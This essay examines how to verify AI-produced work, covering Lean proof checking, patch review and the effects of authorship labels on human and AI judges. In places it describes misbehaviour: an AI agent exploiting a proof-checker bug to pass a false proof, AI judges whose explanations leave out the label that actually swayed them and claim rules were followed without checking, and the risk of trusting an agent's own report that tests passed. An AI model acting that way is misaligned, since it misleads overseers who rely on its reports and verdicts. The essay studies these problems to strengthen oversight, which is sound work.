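A proof checker establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement is what people meant. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in his Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Two lines of Lean appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that no natural numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. The statement compiles, but it is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and setting a, b and c to 0 satisfies the equation. Nobody could prove that version, so the mistake would be noticed, but a mistake that made a statement too easy to prove might not be.

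A Lean proof may also establish less than the paper it accompanies. Buzzard found that about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code don't even state the paper's main theorem in Lean. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, so if a reader took "with Lean code" to mean "machine-checked", the mistake would be the reader's own.

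Anthropic acknowledges in its files for the invariant subspace paper that no machine checks whether the Lean statement matches the paper's. It also lists some differences in how the two versions build the operator and estimate its size. A person has to read the formal statement and confirm that it correctly expresses each term that matters: bounded, closed and Hilbert. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) did this by tracing each term back to the definitions in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and confirmed that the statement concerns Hilbert spaces and not just Banach spaces. As a test, the auditors also made the statement false by deleting the word "closed", and the proof no longer passed.

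Reading the statement is usually far quicker than reading the proof, but some statements are long. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry. According to Buzzard, the theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in a library that an AI wrote, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them. Until someone does, a reader is partly trusting the AI that wrote the definitions. This problem did not arise for the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib already contained a definition that experts had vetted before the proof existed. The prover therefore could not influence what had to be proved.

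Checkers can have bugs as well. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that Lean's developers recommend running several independently written checkers because a bug in one will hopefully not be in another. For the same reason, a second reviewer with different blind spots is worth more than a second run of the first. In 2026, people using AI found several bugs in Lean's checkers within a short time, and some wondered whether an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner, who wrote one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, hasn't seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. But authorship could still matter here, because a checker with an obscure bug would almost never pass an honest mistake, yet might pass a false proof from an author who went looking for the bug. Running several checkers makes that much harder, and Breitner's checker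 has a formal proof of its own.

Checking an output makes its author irrelevant only to the person who does the checking. Everyone else relies on someone's report that the check was done. Sutherland (2026) states in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that he ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A reader who had only that page would be relying partly on Claude's reports about a proof that Claude helped write. The worry is small here because dozens of other people compiled the same code and got the same exported proof. It would be much larger for a software patch if the only evidence of testing were the agent's statement that the tests passed.

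### Why the author matters more for tests

In *We have proof automation now*, the cryptography engineer Adam Langley (2026) makes the same separation between a proof and its author for software. Langley says that once the statement is correct, in principle only the proof's existence matters, not its contents. Proving things about programs used to be extremely laborious. Langley cites the team behind seL4, an operating-system kernel, who spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the code. Language models could now do much of that work, so the maintainer may soon be able to demand proof that the upload code never writes past the end of its buffer, and stop caring who wrote the proof.

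"Introduces no security flaw" still has no formal statement, so the maintainer will mostly have to rely on tests. Even enthusiasts for proof rely on them. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes building a complete web application in a language designed for proofs. The developer proved only a few properties and defined success as passing two official test suites, one that sends requests to the server and one that clicks through the site in a browser.

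Tests try only some inputs, so they can miss a flaw, and how likely they are to miss it depends on who wrote the code. Suppose there is a 9.6% chance that the patch is flawed, the figure left after the good reviewer's approval when a is 0.999. If the contributor is honest and the tests would catch 80% of accidental flaws, a clean result lowers the chance to about 2.1%. But if the contributor is an attacker who has read the tests and made sure that any flaw avoids them, the patch will pass whether or not it is flawed, so the chance remains 9.6%. The code and the test results could be identical in both cases. A complete proof of the right statement would leave no such gap for an attacker.

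The maintainer can reduce this dependence by using tests the contributor hasn't seen, including ones that generate new random inputs. For the same reason, tests the maintainer chooses are worth more than tests that came with the patch.

Running the code can itself be risky. Buzzard compiled Anthropic's Lean code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because AI-generated code could in theory delete all his files. The maintainer should do the same with a stranger's patch.

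### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose merging a flawed patch would cost the project 1,000, in whatever units it uses. With a 9.6% chance of a flaw, merging on the strength of the report costs 96 on average. A direct check costs 20 and catches 80% of flaws. It therefore saves

0.80 × 0.096 × 1,000 = 76.8

on average, or 56.8 after paying for the check. (This assumes that fixing a flaw before merging costs little and that false alarms are rare.)

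In general, a check is worthwhile if

chance of an error × loss from an error × share of errors caught > cost of the check

With these figures, the maintainer should check whenever the chance of a flaw is above 2.5%. For the trusted colleague whose patches are safe 95% of the time, that chance is only about 0.6% once the reviewer approves. The check would save about 4.4 on average and cost 20, so the maintainer should skip it unless the possible loss is above roughly 4,500. Security flaws in widely installed software, unlike misspelt menu items, can easily cost that much more than a check.

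Checking the content also reduces what the maintainer gains from checking the signature. In the earlier example with a at 0.90, the report has a 16.3% chance of a flaw and an average loss of 163. A perfect test of authorship would expose an impostor about one time in six. Half of those patches are flawed, so refusing them all would save about 84. But if the maintainer also runs the content check, which catches 80% of flaws whoever wrote the report, the authorship test saves only about 17 more. If the content check caught every flaw, the authorship test would save nothing. Testing a signature usually takes seconds, so it is still worth doing to save 17, but a project that has to choose should run the content check, which alone saves about 130 and costs 20.

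Checking a signature takes about the same time for a small patch as for a huge one, but checking content can take far more time and computing power as the content grows. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He could compile the proof only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A maintainer who receives hundreds of patches a week can't examine them all closely, but can use authorship to decide which ones to check first.

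The author can also make checking easier. Karnatak and colleagues argue that users of an AI system need to see which evidence supports which claim, and that citations alone don't show this if nobody can tell whether the source supports the claim. For the upload patch, a report could name the lines that enforce the length limit and include a test that the maintainer can run. If that cut the cost of the check from 20 to 5, checking would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a flaw was above about 0.6%, and the maintainer would have to take far fewer of the agent's verdicts on trust.

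## Showing author information without misleading the judge

A project that uses authorship to decide which patches to check first has to show somebody the author's name. The calculations above assume that whoever sees the name changes their confidence by about the right amount. In experiments, people and AI models often change it too much, or let the name affect their answer to a question it isn't relevant to.

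### The browser padlock

For more than twenty years, web browsers showed a padlock beside the address of any site that used HTTPS, which encrypts the connection and checks a certificate for the site's domain name. The padlock meant that the browser had a private connection to whoever controlled that domain, whether or not they were honest. A criminal could register a misspelt version of a bank's address and get a certificate for it, often for free.

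The security company PhishLabs found the browser padlock icon on about 25% of phishing sites (fake pages that collect passwords) in the third quarter of 2017, 49% a year later and 83% in early 2021. More than 80% of respondents to the company's 2017 survey thought the green padlock meant that a site was legitimate or safe. Google's Chrome team reported in May 2023 that only 11% of participants in its 2021 study understood precisely what the icon meant.

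That September, Chrome replaced the padlock with a neutral settings symbol. The team explained that encryption had become normal, that nearly all phishing sites used it too, and that people still took the padlock as a sign that a site was trustworthy.

Suppose that 95% of honest sites and 83% of phishing sites had a padlock. Seeing a padlock would multiply the odds that a site is honest by only 0.95/0.83, or about 1.1. But a missing padlock would be more than three times as common among phishing sites as among honest ones (17% against 5%). Chrome kept the more informative signal by continuing to mark unencrypted pages "Not secure". Similarly, a project whose pipeline signs every review could show a warning beside unsigned reviews and nothing beside signed ones.

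The browser padlock was better evidence that a site was legitimate when few criminals got certificates. Any tick that attackers can easily get will probably lose its value in the same way, while users continue to trust it as much as before.

### What labels do to people

Platforms and governments mostly use a plainer label, "AI-generated". Users generally say they want such labels, according to the research overview in *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), but experiments on the labels' effects have produced conflicting results.

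For *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026), Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts in April 2025 and asked whether each pictured event had really happened. Half the pictures were news photographs, and AI tools had made or altered the rest. One group saw no labels, and the other two each saw one label, "AI-generated" or "Misleading", on three of the six AI pictures. The labels lowered ratings of the pictures that carried them by 0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations, or about nine points on a 100-point scale. The small print under both labels mentioned AI, so the experiment couldn't fully separate the effect of a label about origin from that of a label about truth, and the similar drops don't show that people ignored the difference.

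Pictures without a label gained 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth as much as the labelled ones lost. People seem to have reasoned that an AI picture would have had a label. This worries Pawelczyk and colleagues, because no platform will label every fake. Their estimates suggest that much of the gain was deserved, though. Real photographs gained 2.4 points, while unlabelled AI pictures gained 1.1, which could have been chance. With those figures, labelling would lower belief in fakes overall as long as the labels reached more than about 11% of them. (This assumes that the gain stays the same when labels are rarer, which the experiment didn't test.)

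Knowing whether a picture is real does not settle whether the claim beside it is true. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two survey experiments in which 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. Labelling AI pictures made people see the pictures as less authentic, as intended, but it also made people less likely to believe and share the posts, even when the claims were true.

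*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,354 people in the EU and the US saw 24 posts that combined true or false claims with AI or human-made pictures. People mostly treated an AI label as a sign that the claim was false and a missing label as a sign that it was true, rather than thinking harder about every post or about the labelled ones. With labels, they correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims with AI pictures, compared with 82.1% without labels. But they also rejected more true claims with AI pictures and accepted more false claims with human-made ones.

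To measure how well people told true claims from false ones, the team used a statistic called sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

The score is z(H) − z(FA), where H is the share of true claims a person accepts, FA is the share of false claims they accept, and z converts each share into a position on a normal curve. Someone who can't tell true claims from false ones scores 0. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. A person with no bias toward accepting or rejecting claims would be right about 59% of the time at the first score and 58% at the second. Lawmakers hoped labels would help, but the average score was slightly lower with them, a difference that is only just statistically significant.

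In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang (2026) describe asking 433 people in China in spring 2024 to rate the credibility of eight health posts written by GPT-4 in the style of the social network Weibo. A red notice saying the text had been detected as AI-generated lowered the ratings of true posts by about 0.2 on a five-point scale but raised the ratings of false ones. They suggest that readers see machines as objective, which makes false claims that sound factual more credible, but also as cold, which makes careful explanations less credible. They add that attitudes to AI are more favourable in China than in the West.

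The labels may simply have made readers less sure of their own judgement. Lin and Zhang had selected true posts that a test group rated above 3.5 and false posts that it rated between 1.5 and 2.5, so less certainty would pull both kinds towards the middle of the scale, whatever readers thought of AI. With only four posts of each kind, the result could also depend on the particular rumours. Labels made it harder to tell true claims from false ones both in this experiment and in the one by Höltervennhoff and colleagues. The results for false claims seem to conflict, though, because Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labels made people *less* likely to believe false claims with AI pictures.

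### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from asking people different things. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) asked readers of one article several questions. Their sample of 3,861 British adults was better than most because it came from a panel recruited at random from postal addresses. In mid-2024, everyone read a news article about universal basic income, and half also saw a line at the end saying that ChatGPT had generated it. The line lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 on a five-point scale, or 4.1% of the range, and made people less interested in learning more about the policy. It had no significant effect on their support for the policy or their general worry about misinformation.

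*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) also found that author labels made no significant difference to how much arguments persuaded people, although 94.6% of those who saw a label believed it. About 1,500 Americans each read an argument written by GPT-4o about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. On average, the arguments moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points.

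The two studies do conflict on accuracy, since Gallegos and colleagues found no significant effect there either. The wording may explain the conflict, because "expert AI model" sounds more reassuring than "ChatGPT". It may also be due to chance. If people's answers varied by about one point around the average, a study with 500 people per group would miss a drop of 0.163 roughly a quarter of the time. According to Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025), the researchers also corrected factual errors by hand, so readers had less to find fault with.

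In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI pictures and source labels affect what readers do. They gave 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a real photograph or a nearly identical AI picture, with or without a line stating the picture's source, and then offered them the outlet's newsletter. Between 36.5% and 39.3% of each group signed up, and neither the picture nor the label made a significant difference. Of those shown the real photograph, 47.2% thought it was AI-made when it had no label, and 42.9% still did when it carried the news agency's credit.

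People who thought the picture was AI-made were about ten points less likely to sign up, even when it was real. Adena and colleagues conclude that beliefs about the picture drive behaviour. But they couldn't assign those beliefs at random, and someone who already disliked the article might be quicker to call its picture fake. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) finds a similar link, that people tend to credit the art they like to human artists, and acknowledges that the liking could cause the belief or the belief could cause the liking.

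These experiments suggest that labels most affect judgments closely tied to where the content came from, such as whether a picture is real. Labels have less effect on whether an article seems accurate, and almost none on whether people support the policy or sign up. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a study of flattering chatbots, fits this pattern. It found that a basic "this is AI" notice had no measurable effect. Explicit warnings that the chatbot tends to flatter people lowered trust in it slightly, but had little effect on how far people followed its advice.

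The maintainer should worry that a colleague who reads "written by a model that often misses length checks" may sincerely say they trust the report less and still merge the patch.

*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with human-written Airbnb profiles. Telling readers that AI had written a profile lowered their trust in it only when they believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. A maintainer's queue usually contains such a mix of human and AI work.

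### When a shift is an error

Who made something is evidence, so none of this yet shows that people were wrong to respond to labels. Changing your mind because of a label is an error only to the extent that the change differs from what the author's reliability on that task justifies.

Pawelczyk and colleagues asked people whether a pictured event had happened. An AI label was excellent evidence that the picture didn't show a real event, so people were right to lower their ratings, perhaps by more than the nine points they did. Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked about the claim beside the picture, and they had balanced their posts so that AI pictures accompanied true claims as often as false ones. The label therefore contained no information about whether the claim was true, and every change it caused in people's judgments was a mistake. Outside the laboratory, posts with AI pictures might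 be false more often. If so, distrusting them is a sensible rule, even though it will sometimes lead a reader to doubt a true post.

The article about basic income is harder to judge. ChatGPT made enough factual errors in 2024 that a drop of 4.1% of the scale might have been about right. The experiment can't show whether it was, because it didn't measure how accurate such articles usually were. A related problem, noted in the EEG study, is that many label experiments use only human-made material, so they measure the label's effect but not whether the true source makes any difference.

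A maintainer can also overreact by counting the same weakness twice. Suppose that model A's approvals are right 96% of the time and model B's 84%. Model B's reports are often visibly thin, so a careful reader already marks many of them down without knowing who wrote them. Among reports that the maintainer finds equally convincing, A is right 95% of the time and B 90%. A maintainer who learns that B wrote one of these reports should therefore be about five points less confident in it than if A had written it. Taking off the full 12-point difference between the models would penalise the report again for thinness that the maintainer had already taken into account when reading it.

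The useful figure is therefore the author's record among reports that look equally good. To get it, the maintainer has to write down how good each report looks before learning who wrote it.

### How labels affect AI judges

The overseer may be an AI model, since developers now use models to grade essays, compare other models and review code. One might expect names to influence a model less than they would a person.

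Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, tested this with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They took thirty of the versions in English translation and had AI models write their own. Judges then chose which of two passages better matched a given style. Some judges saw no names, some saw the true authors, and some saw the labels "human" and "AI" swapped.

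In a study that used 14 models as both writers and judges and collected 17,596 responses, the judges picked the AI passage 54.5% of the time without labels, 39.9% with true labels and 65.7% with reversed labels. The study's main figure is the 25.8-point difference between true and reversed labels. Adding true labels lowered the AI passage's share by 14.6 points, and that comparison is closer to what would happen in practice. In a companion experiment with passages by GPT-4, swapping the labels changed the choices of 556 people by 13.7 points and those of 13 models by 34.3 points. Neutral wording produced the same pattern, and so did calling the author "an award-winning AI".

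Most of these choices are matters of taste, so it is hard to say which verdict was correct. One exercise, though, bans the letter *e*. The translation of Queneau's version obeys the rule, and GPT-4's breaks it nine times. Judges could check this by counting letters, so the labels shouldn't have mattered. But AI judges chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 runs when the labels were true and in 23 of 36 when they were reversed. People chose GPT-4's version less often when they thought a human had written it, though only about thirty people saw each set of labels.

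Haverals and Martin suggest that training on human preferences taught the models to defer to anything human. If that is the cause, the bias would carry over to reviews of code, but their experiments don't test this.

Models also respond to being told that something is their own work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to separate this effect from models' liking for their own prose. They had ten models each choose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, thirty times, and then rate their own and one another's selections. Since the ingredients were already written, no judge could recognise its own style. Without labels, seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average ratings. Kimi K2.6 rated its own 1.09 points higher on a seven-point scale, but nearly every other judge liked Kimi's selections too. The overall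 preference vanished once the researchers adjusted for quality and for each judge's harshness, and excluded two judges whose ratings mostly fell on two neighbouring scores.

Chae and colleagues paired selections that a judge had rated about equally and labeled each one as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The label "your own" raised ratings by 0.43 points compared with the label "another", whoever had made the selection, and the true source made no measurable difference. In a follow-up with full research proposals, the same labels shifted overall scores by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale. A model told that a proposal was its own rated it as more novel but slightly less feasible, so the effect isn't simply favoritism toward its own work.

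In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) found much weaker effects from AI labels. Four models rated how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on topics such as healthcare and the war in Ukraine, each under ten descriptions of its source. Without a source, agreement averaged above 90%. Naming an AI author usually changed it little, and three of the four models agreed slightly less with statements attributed to them. The exception was a human label, "a person from China", which lowered DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement by about 6% overall and by about 24% on international politics.

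The methods could account for much of the difference in size. Haverals and Martin made judges choose between two passages of similar quality, where a slight bias can reverse the verdict. Germani and Spitale asked for a rating of mostly uncontroversial statements, where the same bias would move the score by a point or two. The 0.43 points that Chae and colleagues found is about 7% of their scale, which also sounds smaller than 25.8 points. Labels will probably matter more when a maintainer has an AI judge choose between two similar reviews than when the judge scores each review separately.

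Newer models may behave differently. The table gives the models and dates.

| Study | Date | Judges | Effect of the label or source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germani and Spitale | May 2025 | o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2, Mistral | Mostly small for AI authors; up to 24% for "a person from China" on one group of topics |
| Haverals and Martin | September 2026; tests in spring 2025 | 14 models, including GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick | 25.8 points between true and reversed labels |
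| Chae and colleagues | August 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, Qwen3.6-Plus, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 3 | 0.43 points out of 7 between "your own" and "another" |
| Hong | November 2026 | Six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 | Preferred their own output to better human work |

Hong's result, from Epoch AI's tests on its own research tasks, is the most recent and the closest to real work. It seems hard to reconcile with the finding by Chae and colleagues that self-preference disappears when judges can't see who made what. But a model may favour its own work either because it recognises it or because its standards match its habits. A model that treats length as a sign of thoroughness will write long reports and also reward them. Story ingredients from a fixed list leave much less room for that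 second kind of preference. Hiding the author's name would help only with the first kind, so the maintainer still shouldn't let a model approve its own patch, even anonymously.

### Reasons that leave out the real reason

An overseer might hope to catch this kind of bias by asking the judge to explain its verdict. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, February 2026) checked whether such explanations mention the label. Six judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 235B, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 70B) each compared pairs of answers with invented labels, such as "expert", "human" or "LLM", and the researchers then swapped the labels.

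The judges generally preferred experts to other humans, humans to language models, and language models to unknown sources. On factual questions, source labels shifted the choices of GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Llama 3 by only 6 or 7 points. But the judges almost never mentioned the source in their explanations (usually in 0% of cases, and rarely in more than 2%). Dates had a larger effect. Claude 3 Haiku's choices between pieces of creative writing shifted by 71 points depending on which one was labelled "new", and it never mentioned the date in its explanations.

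Haverals and Martin compared 5,846 pairs of explanations. In each pair, the same model discussed the same two passages, once with true authorship labels and once with the labels reversed. The model changed its choice in 32.5% of the pairs, and in 96% of those, at least one argument also changed sides. Claude Sonnet 4 praised Queneau's invented alien words when they were labeled as human-written and called the same words excessive when they were labeled as AI-written.

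When judges argued about clarity both times, they used the argument for the opposite side in only 9% of cases, compared with about 30% for arguments about whether a passage followed its rule. That is odd, because whether a passage follows a rule is usually easier to check than whether it is clear. It suggests that many of the judges said a passage followed the rule without checking.

A person who reads such an explanation sees a sensible argument about the text and cannot detect the label's influence. The maintainer has to rerun the case with a different label and check whether the verdict changes.

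### Judging the content first

These findings support a simple procedure. For the upload patch, it would go like this:

1. A colleague or a script removes the author's name from the report, along with phrases that give it away.
2. The judge reads the report and the patch, then records a verdict, a degree of confidence and the reasons.
3. The judge learns who wrote the report, along with that author's record on this kind of patch and any known faults.
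4. The judge may change the verdict only by naming a fact about the author that somebody else can check and that bears on this task.

The maintainer would have a good reason to change the assessment if the developer had recalled this version for missing length checks. Knowing that the model is small would justify a change only if the maintainer has results showing that small models miss more flaws in reports that look equally good. The calculation in the previous section then determines how large the change should be.

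The evidence for the first two steps is fairly good. Judges can't react to a label they can't see, and Chae and colleagues found that apparent self-preference disappeared under blind rating once they accounted for differences in quality. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which readers who didn't know the source rated computer-written news articles as more credible than human ones, but still rated articles more favourably when a label said a human had written them. A record of the blind verdict would at least have made that reversal visible.

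Reading blind has limits, though. A judge may guess the author from the style. Even when the ten models could only select from the fixed list of story ingredients, a simple statistical program identified the model 50.7% of the time, five times the rate of chance. And when a report contains only the claim "introduces no security flaw", a blind judge has little to assess. The judge should then answer "I can't tell" and give a lot of weight to the author's record. The procedure works best on reports that include tests and a list of the lines checked.

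The last step is the doubtful one. *Beauty Is Human* reports that telling people AI made a work still lowers their opinion of it even after they form a first impression without knowing, so recording a blind verdict doesn't by itself protect it. Requiring a reason is supposed to protect it, but none of the experiments here tested such a rule, and the invented explanations that Haverals and Martin collected suggest that AI judges could easily supply one. The reason therefore has to be a fact about the author that another person can look up, not a new opinion about the text.

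The rule could also make judges too stubborn. Someone who has just written "safe, 90%" may be reluctant to change it, even after seeing a recall notice. A script can handle the clearest cases by rejecting reports from recalled versions before anyone reads them. It can also check signatures then, so the judge never sees a reassuring tick.

Blinding is easier to enforce on an AI judge than on a human colleague, who may remember who was working on the patch. The maintainer can run one session that never receives the author's name, save its verdict, and then give both the name and the verdict to a separate session.

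What the judge sees at the third step also matters. The label "AI-generated" is nearly useless to someone who already knows that AI agents write most of the reviews. "This version missed 3 of 30 planted flaws in upload code" is at least relevant. The display should also have no ambiguous blanks. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe an experiment by Pennycook and colleagues on news headlines, in which adding "Verified" labels removed the undeserved boost that false headlines got from having no warning. Similarly, the maintainer's screen could show either "tests run" or "tests not run" beside every report. The Microsoft team's proposal to show the public only strong results would leave many more blanks, a drawback to weigh against its benefits.

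A project can test whether revealing the author helps the judge by looking only at the verdicts that change. Suppose the judge reviews old patches whose flaws the maintainer already knows, and changes 40 verdicts after learning who wrote each patch. If the names didn't help, about 20 of those changes would be from wrong to right, and the chance of 27 or more would be only about 2%. A result that high would be good evidence that the judge is using the names well. If the number is close to 20, the project loses nothing by hiding the names for that kind of patch, and if it is well below 20, the project should hide them.
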